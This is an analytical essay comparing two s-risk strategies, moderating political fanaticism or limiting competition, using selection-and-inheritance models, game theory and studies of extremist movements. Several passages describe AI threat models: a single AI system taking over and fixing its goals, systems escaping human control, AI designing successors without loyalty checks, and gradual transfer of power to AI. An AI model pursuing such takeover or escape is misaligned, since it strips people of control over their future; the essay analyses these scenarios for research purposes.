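# Reducing suffering risks when competition shapes values: moderating fanaticism or limiting competition

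## The choice between moderating politics and limiting competition

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on preventing them. One choice these people face is between changing what people value and changing how hard people have to compete. For example, a donor with a single grant to make could fund work against political hatred, such as a campaign for voting rules that reward parties willing to form coalitions. The donor could instead fund an organization that brings American and Chinese experts together to draft an agreement against racing to build ever more powerful AI.

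Whether a grant would do more good by moderating politics or by limiting competition depends on what shapes values in the distant future. If future rulers inherit the values of people alive today, making politics less hateful now would make those rulers less hateful. But if competition determines which values survive, the gains from a generation of work on political culture could vanish, and slowing the competition might do more good. Writers on suffering risks recommend both kinds of work, but none seems to have compared them at length, so anyone comparing them has to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

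### Suffering on purpose and suffering as a by-product

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, sets the threshold for a suffering risk at severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Factory farming falls short of that, although the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to figures Anthony DiGiovanni cites in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Tobias Baumann (2018) writes in *A typology of s-risks* that an outcome would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude to qualify. Space settlement could make suffering on that scale possible, especially if artificial minds can suffer, which philosophers still dispute.

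Baumann sorts the risks by cause. In an *agential* suffering risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, out of hatred or sadism, as punishment, or to carry out a threat. In an *incidental* one, the suffering is a by-product. Animals suffer on factory farms, for example, because the cheapest way to produce meat involves misery, and a future economy could come to depend on suffering artificial minds for much the same reason. Baumann also includes natural suffering, like that of wild animals, but finds it less worrying on a cosmic scale.

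The distinction matters to the donor because work against political hatred mainly addresses suffering that somebody wants. The speaker in 2017 thought evil intent made up only a tiny part of the danger, whereas David Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, think it plausible that agential risks account for most expected suffering. They differ partly in their definitions, since Althaus and colleagues count threats between rivals as agential, while the 2017 speaker treated conflict as a separate source. Still, a donor who agrees with the 2017 speaker has less reason to start with work against political hatred.

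### Fanaticism, conviction and partisan dislike

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a combination of three traits. Fanatics are dogmatically certain about facts and morals, and regard doubt itself as evil. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them". And they will use any means, including mass violence. Each trait can vary separately, and the most dangerous fanatics score high on all three. Althaus and colleagues give the example of a "Bayesian Nazi", who would treat Nazi beliefs as only probable and could still change his mind. Someone full of hatred but unwilling to use violence would do much less harm.

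Strong moral conviction differs from fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, yet he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. Ordinary partisan dislike also falls well short of fanaticism. Althaus and colleagues place even hyper-partisan activists in a broad middle ground, along with religious traditionalists and conspiracy theorists. A voter who detests the other party but accepts its election victories shows some tribalism but few other signs of fanaticism.

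This gap is a problem for the donor because a campaign against polarization mostly reaches people in that middle ground. Its value for preventing suffering risks depends on whether mutual hostility produces fanatics. Althaus and colleagues point to Weimar Germany, where Communists and Nazis together took 13 percent of the vote in 1928 and 56 percent by 1933, while street violence by each side provoked more from the other. But Germany had also lost a war and gone through an economic collapse, and we can't judge from one such case how strong the link is in calmer countries. Althaus and colleagues see only milder versions of the dynamic in Western politics today.

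### The two strategies

Moderation here means any work that makes political culture less fanatical or less hostile. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, compulsory voting and deliberative citizens' assemblies. Althaus and colleagues would add defending liberal democracy and its principles, such as tolerance, free debate and the rule of law.

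Limiting competition means weakening or ending selection among rivals through agreements, defensive technology or a common authority. Agreements are the most familiar route, and the usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because ideological enemies signed it when the alternative threatened all of them. For AI, groups such as the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, promote frameworks for US-China coordination.

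Althaus and colleagues mildly favor both kinds of work. None of the political measures they review scores exceptionally well on importance, tractability and neglectedness combined, and they expect more leverage from work directly on AI, such as keeping fanatics from controlling the most powerful systems. Their reason for wanting cooperation between great powers is narrower than the donor's. They worry that war gives fanatics opportunities, as when the United States armed Islamist fighters against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, but they do not argue that rivalry gradually selects for worse values.

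DiGiovanni notes that many people already work on polarization because they want better government, so a donor who cares about suffering risks may add little. The same is surely true of diplomacy between great powers, though less so of agreements designed for the very long run.

According to Baumann, whether improving values is the best way to reduce suffering risks depends, among other things, on how likely values are to lock in instead of continuing to drift.

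### Selection, inheritance, drift and lock-in

*Selection* occurs when values become more or less common because their holders gain or lose power, resources, followers or descendants. For example, the spread of agriculture led larger groups to live close together, and larger groups did better with hierarchical organization. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, think this probably shifted values from egalitarianism toward acceptance of rank.

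*Inheritance* is the passing of values from present people and institutions to those who hold power later. For example, Christianity and Islam both built on Judaism, so teachings from a small ancient people now reach billions. Moderation relies on inheritance, because its supporters hope that a more tolerant generation will pass on its tolerance. They start from a fairly good position. Althaus and colleagues estimate that the three states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) account for about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

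Values can also change without anyone choosing the change or any competitive advantage causing it, which is called *value drift*. In the Soviet Union and communist China, old leaders died and their successors turned out to want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. It is unclear how much aging matters more generally. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

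*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer sets of values have a real chance of guiding the future. Every past attempt at global lock-in has failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten and gave monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old practices gradually returned, and people demolished many of the monuments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before its enemies destroyed it.

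The next attempt might go better because transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could remove several of the old causes of failure. Digital systems don't age, and error correction lets them store a detailed statement of values without loss. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with human-level AI, an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

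### Three futures for values

The future could unfold in roughly three ways. One is a takeover, in which a single AI system improves itself far faster than its rivals, gains overwhelming power and keeps its goals fixed throughout. The goals it had when it pulled ahead would then shape everything afterwards.

Another possibility is faithful succession, in which many AI systems share the economy and each designs replacements with exactly its own values. The initial mix of values then becomes permanent. Finnveden and colleagues describe conditions that might produce this without much deliberate effort: all major technologies already exist, people no longer die of old age, anyone can cheaply build AI that stays loyal to any goal, and AI systems are equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals. They consider this combination "not very unlikely".

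Alternatively, competition may continue, again with many systems and many generations of replacements. In this case, the mix of values keeps shifting because copying is imperfect and some values help their holders win. One reason to expect this is that checking the loyalty of a more capable successor takes time and resources. A power that cares little about what its successors value can skip the checks and expand sooner. Agents with better values might respond by copying whatever strategy wins, known as strategy-stealing, but that helps only if they can keep their values intact while doing so.

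The writer who drew this threefold division thinks it more than 30 percent likely that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely, at least to some degree. This number is a personal judgment, not the output of a model. The writer doesn't claim to be confident that the thesis is correct, only that most people who think about the subject give it too little weight. According to Althaus and colleagues, users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 74 percent chance that several powers will coexist after transformative AI. That forecast counts against a takeover, but it doesn't address whether those powers would pass on their values faithfully or go on competing with values that change.

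### What each grant buys

Moderating politics looks like a strong option if an AI takeover is coming and people will control the system that takes over. The outcome then depends on who those people are. Althaus and colleagues remark that an AI that faithfully served Stalin probably wouldn't bring about a utopia. Moderation lowers the chance that someone like him is in charge when the takeover happens, but it does little good if the system escapes human control and pursues goals that nobody gave it.

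The case for moderation is stronger still with faithful succession. If fanatics would hold 10 percent of all power when copying becomes perfect, and moderation beforehand cuts this to 5 percent, the reduction lasts as long as civilization does. Althaus and colleagues warn that fanatics who control even 1 percent of the reachable universe could cause astronomical suffering. They also consider the objection that today's political swings will average out over thousands of years, but answer that the swings may not have time to do so if transformative AI arrives within a decade.

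Under continuing competition, the same 5 percent is only a starting point. If fanatics do better than their rivals, their share will climb again after a delay, and if they do worse, moderation has only sped up a decline that would have happened anyway. Either way, the donor can no longer assume that the effect will last. This is an inference from what selection means, and nobody has tested it on actual political movements. Moderation could still be worthwhile if the delay keeps the fanatics' share low until a lock-in that would otherwise have happened near their peak. Early conditions can also have effects that competition never erases, much as living things still carry traits that are hundreds of millions of years old.

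The value of limiting competition follows roughly the opposite pattern. Under faithful succession there is little selection left to limit, although rivals could still go to war. If competition continues, an agreement to limit it acts on the process that would undo moderation. Such an agreement might also help before a takeover by reducing the pressure to rush. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics in AI at 16.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. That estimate concerns developers and states that release unsafe systems as they race, not the slow replacement of one set of values by another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) comes closer to the donor's worry. The risks it describes include a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, driven by competitive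 incentives, which could happen even if each system did what its users intended.

All this assumes that competition would make values worse, which some people doubt. Beren Millidge argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025) that kindness and fairness evolved because groups that cooperate beat those that don't, and that values freed from competitive pressure tend to become strange. If so, an agreement that ended competition might remove one of the things that keep values decent. Joe Carlsmith, in a talk on whether goodness can compete (2025), considers the opposite possibility, that good values are inherently at a disadvantage against values that prize only growth.

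The donor's hardest problem therefore arises if competition continues to shape values, though nobody has shown that this will happen. The donor would then need to know how much moderation would survive competition and whether rivals could limit it without unacceptable downsides. The 30 percent is a lower bound, and the writer who gave it ends up thinking continued competition is at least about as likely as the alternatives. However, the politics of the next few decades could still permanently settle which values prevail.

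## How selection and inheritance together determine later values

How much of the donor's work would survive a long competition depends on how quickly people with one set of values gain on everyone else and how faithfully each generation passes on its values. A small model can combine these two rates to show what the donor would need to find out, but it can't make forecasts because nobody has measured either rate for a political ideology over many generations.

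### The odds formula

Suppose each fanatic who holds power leaves f successors with the same values and about the same influence, and each non-fanatic who holds power leaves g. The successors might be children, converts, recruits to an institution or AI systems. After one generation, the ratio of fanatics to non-fanatics is f/g times what it was. This ratio is the *odds* of fanaticism. If 10 percent of those in power are fanatics, the odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.111.

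It helps to write f/g as e^s, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and s is the *competitive advantage* of fanaticism. When s is small, it is close to the percentage by which the odds grow: an s of 0.05 means growth of about 5 percent per generation. A negative s means that the odds shrink. If s stays the same for T generations, the odds change by the same factor T times:

odds after T generations = starting odds × e^(sT)

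The exponent sT is the *cumulative selection*. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses a continuous version of the same mathematics, the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Under this equation, a group's share of the population grows or shrinks depending on how far its propagation rate is above or below the average. Crawford first applies it to people who care about the far future and people who don't. If the first group starts at 1 percent of the population and has a propagation rate of 1.5, while everyone else has a rate of 1, it reaches about 10 percent after five steps and 60 percent after ten. Crawford also says that a 10 percent advantage would take the group from 1 to 5 percent within seven steps, but this seems to be a mistake, since the equation gives about 17 steps. A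 step can be a year or a decade. The model also works if it counts people by their influence, which is what matters for suffering risks.

Fanatics start with 10 percent of all power in one possible future and 5 percent in another, where moderation has reduced their share.

| Cumulative selection (sT) | Final share from 10% | Final share from 5% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.075% | 0.035% | 0.04 |
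| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 8.0% | 7.5 |
| 2.6 | 59.9% | 41.5% | 18.5 |
| 5 | 94.3% | 88.7% | 5.6 |

Without selection, the gain from moderation lasts. Strong selection shrinks it, because fanatics become rare in both futures if selection works against them and dominant in both if it favors them. Moderate selection in their favor widens the initial gap between their shares in the two futures. The gap peaks at about 18.5 points when sT is near 2.6, because fanatics who started at 10 percent then hold a majority and those who started lower don't. Early moderation therefore changes shares most if competition favors fanatics moderately and then stops.

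The odds in the first future always remain 2.11 times those in the second. If s is positive, moderation delays the fanatics by 0.75 divided by s generations. Fanatics who start at 5 percent are therefore 15 generations behind when s is 0.05 and 75 generations behind when s is 0.01. Larger cuts add surprisingly little delay. Making fanatics a thousand times rarer, which no campaign could do, would delay them by only about 138 generations at an s of 0.05.

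Shares of power can also mislead. In the bottom row of the table, moderation doubles the non-fanatics' share from 5.7 to 11.3 percent. In the top row, it halves the fanatics' share, and half of a tiny share could still matter a great deal in a civilization that spans galaxies. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) distinguishes between a group that dies out because rivals take its resources and one that keeps everything it has while its share of a growing total dwindles. The formula doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, but they could involve very different amounts of suffering.

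Bostrom cites data in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 percent more reproductive success than women of other religions. If every child kept its mother's religion, s would be about 0.18, and sT would reach 1.8 after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. Conversion can be far quicker than reproduction. The Communists' and Nazis' combined gains in Weimar Germany correspond to an sT of about 2.1 in five years, though an economic recovery could have reversed much of those gains.

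AI could fit many generations into a short time. If AI systems designed their successors every month, a decade would contain 120 generations, and an advantage of just over 4 percent per generation would bring sT to 5. Selection on values may be unusually weak now. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher, explains the economist Robin Hanson's idea that people today live in a "dreamtime". Because the economy grows much faster than the population, they can hold beliefs that do nothing for their survival. A subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are won't survive long, while Assadi's opinions about a rebellion in Russia make almost no difference to his prospects. Digital minds that copy themselves cheaply could end this period by growing in number faster than the economy.

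### Imperfect inheritance

So far, every successor has kept its predecessor's values. Suppose instead that a fraction m of fanatics' successors turn out not to be fanatics, while the same fraction of everyone else's successors become fanatics. Leave selection aside for a moment. If the fanatical share is x, the share in the next generation is

x(1 − m) + (1 − x)m = m + (1 − 2m)x

The first term on the right does not depend on the fanatics' starting share, so the difference between two futures shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2m in each generation. If 1 percent switch, the factor is 0.98, and after 100 generations about 13 percent of the difference remains, which reduces moderation's five-point gain to two-thirds of a point. The result is very sensitive to m. With 0.1 percent switching, 82 percent of the difference would remain, and with 5 percent switching, almost none would.

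If successors switch at equal rates in both directions, both futures move toward a society in which fanatics hold half of all power, which is unrealistic. If instead 2 percent of fanatics' successors moderate in each generation and only 0.2 percent of other people's successors radicalize, the fanatical share settles near 9 percent from any starting point. Halving the rate of radicalization would bring it down to about 5 percent for as long as the lower rate lasted. Under these assumptions, the donor should care more about what causes radicalization than about how many fanatics there are today.

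Switching can keep fanatics from disappearing even when selection works against them. If they lose ground at 5 percent per generation, but one successor in a thousand switches each way, they level off near 2 percent. Switching can also erode good values. Bostrom discusses "eudaemonic" agents, which value things like love, humor and art for their own sake. He argues that if some of their descendants lose these values, at least as many others must acquire them or the type will decline. Even perfect copying wouldn't save them if the population already contained rivals interested only in multiplying. At an s of 0.1, rivals that began as one in a million would hold half of all power after 138 generations.

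Besides designed successors and rulers who don't age, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes another way to bring m close to zero. A government could have an AI enforce its constitution, store a copy of the original AI, and reload it periodically to check whether later versions had strayed. This would be like Americans being able to ask James Madison what he meant by the US Constitution.

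In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, is less sure that agents will keep their goals. He agrees that agents who plan have a strong incentive to protect them. A book lover, for example, would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from rewiring him to enjoy burning books. But protecting goals looks hard, because those of a society of AI systems may be spread across countless interacting parts rather than stored in one place. Software is also easier to edit than a brain, so AI could speed up value drift unless someone works hard to prevent it.

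Self-improvement adds to the difficulty. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI must prove its changes correct, because otherwise something is bound to go wrong over a billion successive modifications. A one-in-a-million chance of error per modification would produce a thousand errors on average. Tomasik suspects that systems capable of open-ended learning may not allow such proofs. Reloading an uncorrupted original could catch some errors, as long as the old version can understand what the new one is doing.

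Tomasik expects values to change almost beyond recognition before goal preservation works, if it ever does. He points out that it would be very surprising if, of all the creatures that have lived on Earth, 21st-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. This argument is weaker if the technology for preserving values is arriving soon, because the present would then be special for an identifiable reason.

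Christiano has argued that once machines do most of the work and share their owners' values, someone who starts with a given percentage of the world's resources can expect to keep it. Tomasik replies that luck will change people's shares, since some will invest in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com. But as Christiano also says, this kind of luck leaves the *expected* share unchanged, so it makes the donor's results less certain but not smaller on average. Tomasik's stronger objection is that gains and losses often aren't random, since coalitions form against particular groups, sometimes because of their size.

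### When success depends on numbers

Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a group does better or worse as it becomes more common. Tomasik notes that international politics can work either way. When one country threatens to dominate, others may band together against it or join the likely winner.

Competitors can limit a group's success by banding together or specializing against it. In his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without any one species taking over. The more common a species becomes, the more its competitors gain from specializing against it. In such a system, the species return to a stable mixture, so their starting shares have no lasting effect.

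When being common is an advantage, the starting point can determine the outcome. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, is an example. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that players meet at random, each pair plays ten rounds, and players with higher scores leave more successors. Some players always defect. The rest are reciprocators, who cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move.

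Two reciprocators score 30 points each, and two defectors score 10 each. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator loses the first round and scores 9 points to the defector's 14. Reciprocators therefore do better on average only if they make up more than one-seventeenth of the population, or about 5.9 percent. They take over if they start at 10 percent but die out if they start at 5 percent. This difference of five percentage points in starting share, which selection would outweigh in the basic formula, now has a permanent effect. With 100 rounds per pair, however, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent and reciprocators take over in both cases, so the conditions under which people interact can matter more than the initial number of reciprocators.

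The donor's campaign may not be near such a threshold. If fanatics prevail whenever they hold more than 3 percent of power, cutting their share from 10 to 5 percent only slows them down. If they need more than 20 percent, they would have failed without the campaign. Frequency dependence makes moderation extremely valuable in a narrow range of cases, and nobody knows how likely those cases are.

Bargaining can also help a less efficient group survive. Bostrom considers a war over resources among advanced agents that can commit permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents might make a good deal with the coalition that ends up winning, and the winners could not abandon them afterwards. Their survival would then depend on who needed allies at the time, which the odds formula doesn't include.

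Early conditions can have effects that competition never erases, partly because each competitor's environment consists largely of other competitors, and many different combinations of competitors can be stable. But it is hard to plan for a particular effect. Someone might reasonably expect distant successors to resemble present people in many ways without knowing which ways.

### Can patient altruists copy any winning strategy?

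For most living things, values and behavior are closely tied. An animal that likes to help strangers spends energy on them and leaves fewer offspring. Agents who plan far ahead could break this link. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have to survive, gather resources and defend them first. If they plan equally well, they will behave in much the same way until they start using those resources for their ultimate goals.

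Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2013, and Crawford wrote partly in response to it. The argument underlies the idea of strategy-stealing. It implies that s in the formula would be zero for any two groups that differ only in their ultimate goals. Christiano wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the next century may have more children or use their political influence to shape it.

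Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to space. He imagined one civilization that wants to create happy lives and another that only wants to expand. Both send out self-replicating probes, which must carry an AI, astronomical records and a vast technical library whatever their goal. Adding instructions to create good lives once expansion ends might slow a probe by only a trillionth, leaving it a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, the competition would end before such a small delay added up. Shulman's figures are guesses about machines that don't exist, but they illustrate how sT could stay near zero even on a cosmic scale.

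Strategy-stealing protects bad values as well as good ones, because patient fanatics could also hide their aims, cooperate when it benefits them and keep their share of power. If Christiano is right, the donor shouldn't count on competition to eliminate them, and moderating fanaticism becomes more valuable because initial shares of power persist.

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) is unsure whether altruism will survive competition. He finds it plausible that it will, since some altruists will fight for power as hard as anyone else. But much of today's altruism comes from emotions that competition could eliminate, and he is especially unsure about compassion for beings that can offer nothing in return. Cooperation among the powerful is likely to persist because it helps them all, but it wouldn't necessarily extend to animals or to suffering software.

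Tomasik also questions whether patience gives much of an advantage. Corporations and armed forces already plan strategically, and it's hard to see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist. Tomasik distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, so he starts by assuming that the balance between egoism and altruism will be roughly what it is among present-day elites. He still expects the specific values to change a great deal, since they already drift without much evolutionary pressure.

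Crawford adds that people who care about the far future may be slower to act because they worry more about the scale of possible mistakes, unintended effects, and whether they would still endorse their values after further thought. Meanwhile, a leader with no interest in the next century can reshape institutions that last that long. This doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which concerns agents who plan well, but many people with good intentions might lose before they learn to plan that well.

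### Where copying fails

One obstacle is that checking successors' values slows growth, and a group that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the checks. Suppose that making sure new AI systems share one's values reduces growth by 5 percent per generation. A group that checks will end up with more successors who share its values if the checks prevent 8 percent of successors from defecting to other values, but fewer if they prevent only 3 percent. Competition may therefore favor good but imperfect copying of values, particularly when there are new resources to claim and delay is a serious disadvantage. Tomasik likewise expects rival AI systems to face pressure to sacrifice reliable goal preservation for faster improvement.

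Moral constraints can also be a disadvantage, because an agent that refuses to lie, steal or kill can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. This matters especially to people who want to prevent suffering. If the most productive workforce consists of artificial minds that suffer, an altruist who adopts it causes suffering himself. He might accept this in the hope of preventing more suffering later, but someone indifferent to suffering faces no such trade-off. Altruists may also need to protect vulnerable people whom their rivals can ignore. But moral constraints don't always put an agent at a disadvantage, since a good reputation can attract allies.

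Power-maximizing values create a more basic difficulty, since their holders want growth for its own sake. Suppose that burning a galaxy for fuel makes a fleet 1 percent faster. An altruist who wants to build something in that galaxy has a reason not to burn it, but Joe Carlsmith's "locusts" do not. Shulman replies that altruists could burn resources early in the race, when extra speed wins the most territory, and stop as the remaining territory runs out. This works if they can win enough territory without destroying most of what they wanted it for, which depends on the physics of space travel and on how hard it is to defend territory already taken.

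Carlsmith distinguishes such cases from races that all parties would rather avoid. An altruist and an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible both have a use for galaxies, so neither wants to burn them. Each would gain from a deal to slow down if it could trust the other to keep it. An arms race between two states that would both prefer smaller arsenals has the same structure. But locusts want to burn the galaxies and have nothing to gain from stopping, so others would have to prevent agents with such values from arising or becoming powerful.

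Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that coordination can solve the first problem and more worried about the second. For the donor, this means a treaty between rivals could remove much waste and danger but still leave s above zero for the worst values. Removing that advantage might take much more intrusive control over who may create what kind of mind, which also frightens Carlsmith.

### What the model leaves out

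The basic formula treats s as constant, which it almost certainly isn't. It still works when s varies if one adds up the values of s for all generations instead of multiplying a single value by T. Crawford gives an example with ten fanatical groups. At every step, one of the groups spreads at a rate of 2, while the people with good values spread at 1.5. But each group spreads that fast in only one step in ten and otherwise spreads at 0.8, so the people with good values outgrow all of them. A movement that does extremely well in a crisis may therefore still lose over the long run, but only if nothing becomes permanent during the crisis.

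Comparing only two types can also be misleading. In another of Crawford's examples, people with good values start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group grows to just over 20 percent, then declines as the fanatics overtake it. A comparison with only the indifferent majority would have missed this decline. With three or more groups, there may be no best competitor, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The groups' shares of the population might then rise and fall in a cycle.

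Finally, nobody in the model deliberately chooses where competition leads, which may also be true of some of history. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi discusses the theory that farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because farming fed more people on the same land, and larger communities won fights. If the theory is right, sensible local decisions led to an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen, since farmers had more infectious disease and, in many ways, worse lives.

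But people can also change what succeeds. Bostrom suggests that a society could tax ways of life that threaten to crowd out valuable ones and subsidize the valuable ones, which would amount to deliberately choosing s. Someone could also end competition early. According to Forethought, a government that secured its power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20 years, and then 40 more. Competition would in effect have ended at the start of the first decade, so T would be much smaller than the age of the civilization suggests.

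## Whether competition favors fanatical movements

The donor would benefit from knowing even the sign of s, the competitive advantage of fanaticism. But a movement can gain power by winning wars, getting richer, persuading people or having more children, and a trait that helps with one of these can hurt with another.

Althaus and colleagues estimate that liberal democracies control roughly 75 percent of world output, while the three clearly fanatical regimes have 0.5 percent. But using support for ideological violence in surveys as a rough proxy, the same researchers put the number of fanatics at 500 million to 1 billion, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity. This includes perhaps 400 million Muslims, 200 to 250 million Christians, 50 to 400 million ethnic nationalists and 5 to 50 million communists. Most of them must live under governments that aren't fanatical, since the three regimes rule so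 few people. The regimes' small share of output doesn't show that fanaticism is a competitive disadvantage. Poverty and disorder also breed fanatics, so the causation could run either way.

### War and the seizure of power

People who will die for their group are hard for evolutionary theory to explain, because they should leave fewer children than more cautious members. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) uses a computer simulation to show how war could explain why such people exist. Each simulated person can be altruistic (willing to make sacrifices for the group), parochial (hostile to outsiders), both, or neither. Only those with both traits fight.

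Altruism and parochialism are both handicaps within a group. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, but 26 people share that benefit, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Parochial people lose the gains from peaceful contact with other groups. War can outweigh these losses because the groups that win replace the groups that lose.

The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 people who have neither trait. Both traits then appear through random mutation. Groups meet in pairs each generation, and the more parochial people they contain, the likelier the meeting is to turn hostile. According to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. For example, if fighters make up 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of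 the other, a hostile meeting leads to war 30 percent of the time. The stronger group wins 65 percent of these wars, and the rest end in a draw. On each side, 14 percent of the fighters die. A defeated group also loses 75 percent of its survivors, and the winners' children take their places.

Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4 percent of people were fighters and 24 percent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds of people were fighters and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread without the other. Wars in the warlike condition killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation, less than a third of the estimated rate among early humans, so the result doesn't depend on an implausibly high death rate.

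The population occasionally jumped from one condition to the other, sometimes in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. A rise from 4 percent fighters to two-thirds in 200 generations corresponds to an average s of about 0.02. But the population also jumped toward peace, so the sign of s depended on how common fighters already were. This kind of frequency dependence can give the starting share of fighters a permanent effect.

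Choi and Bowles are cautious about applying their results to people today. They modeled genes that may not exist, and they note that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. The fighters in their simulation also lack the dogmatic certainty of real fanatics. Larger groups and more migration both reduced the share of fighters in the simulation, and modern states are large and usually have a lot of migration.

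Recent civil wars are closer to the donor's problem. In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (2017) tries to explain the success of Salafi jihadists, who want to establish a caliphate by force under a very strict version of Islamic law. By 2016, about 70 percent of the major militant groups in Syria were Salafi jihadist, as were half of those in Somalia and 35 percent of those in Iraq. Yet few people in these countries seem to have shared their aims. In a 2013 survey, 91 percent of Iraqi Muslims said suicide bombing was unjustified.

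Walter argues that an extreme ideology solves three problems for a rebel leader. The first is getting people to fight, since they would rather benefit from a victory without risking their lives. Moderate rebels have to offer pay or loot, whereas a religious extremist can promise paradise at no cost.

Another problem is that the leader can't tell who will stay loyal once out of sight. Recruits who give up friends, family and ordinary pleasures to join a strict group show they are serious, and the group doesn't have to spend anything to test them. Leaders who follow the same rules show they are serious too, and Osama bin Laden's austere life set him apart from rivals in this way.

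Finally, supporters expect victorious rebels to start stealing from the state. True believers in the ranks may punish a leader who steals, so even moderate citizens may see extremists as less corruptible. Moderates also prefer to back the likely winner, and groups with dedicated fighters win early battles. Many soldiers of the Free Syrian Army, a more moderate force, defected to ISIS because they thought it was better funded and organized.

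According to Walter, this advantage depends on having many rival factions, little reliable information about them, and weak legal limits on whoever takes power. Shia groups in Iraq and Syria, which were fewer and had stronger local roots, became less extreme than the Sunni groups. The advantage also shrinks as more groups adopt the same ideology, because a fifth jihadist faction stands out less than the first. Extremism also attracts American air strikes, puts off foreign sponsors, and makes it harder to negotiate an end to the war.

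Walter presents a theory with supporting cases, not a statistical test. Counts of militant groups also don't show how much power each group has. Joyce and Fortna point out in *Extremism and Terrorism* that people often call groups extremist because of their extreme actions, which makes any link between extremism and violence true by definition. Walter avoids this circularity by defining extremism as distance from majority opinion.

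If Walter is right, fanatical organizations can spread much faster than fanatical beliefs, because leaders and supporters can adopt an ideology for practical reasons. The donor could therefore persuade people to reject fanaticism without stopping them from backing fanatics in a civil war. Restoring order or reducing corruption might do more to reduce that support.

Other research looks at individual fighters. In *The devoted actor's will to fight*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2017) interviewed 56 men fighting ISIS in northern Iraq, about half of whom had already been wounded. The researchers asked them to choose between the values they held sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan, and the groups they felt closest to. Fifty-nine percent put at least one value ahead of their families, and these men were more willing to make extreme sacrifices. In an online study in Spain, more than 77 percent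 of participants chose their family.

These men were fighting against ISIS, so the study shows that fanatics are not the only people willing to make sacrifices. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade away, whether it is democracy or holy war. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports a survey of 613 people in Taiwan who would help respond to an invasion, including reservists and first responders. Forty-nine percent both held democracy sacred and felt that their identity was inseparable from Taiwan's. In Spain, only 12 percent of a large sample felt this way about democracy and their country, and only after researchers reminded them of terrorist attacks. People who say they would die for something may still run away, although the wounded men in Iraq did express more willingness to sacrifice than the others. If threats make tolerant people more devoted, fanatics who attack them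 will lose some of their advantage.

Devotion can make up for some material weakness. Atran says that since World War II, revolutionaries and insurgents have won with a quarter to a tenth of their opponents' resources. But this describes only the winners, so we can't tell from it how many equally devoted movements failed. At the village of Kudilah, about 90 ISIS fighters fought several hundred opponents in one of the fiercest battles veterans could remember. More than half of the ISIS fighters died, and ISIS later lost Mosul, the largest city it held.

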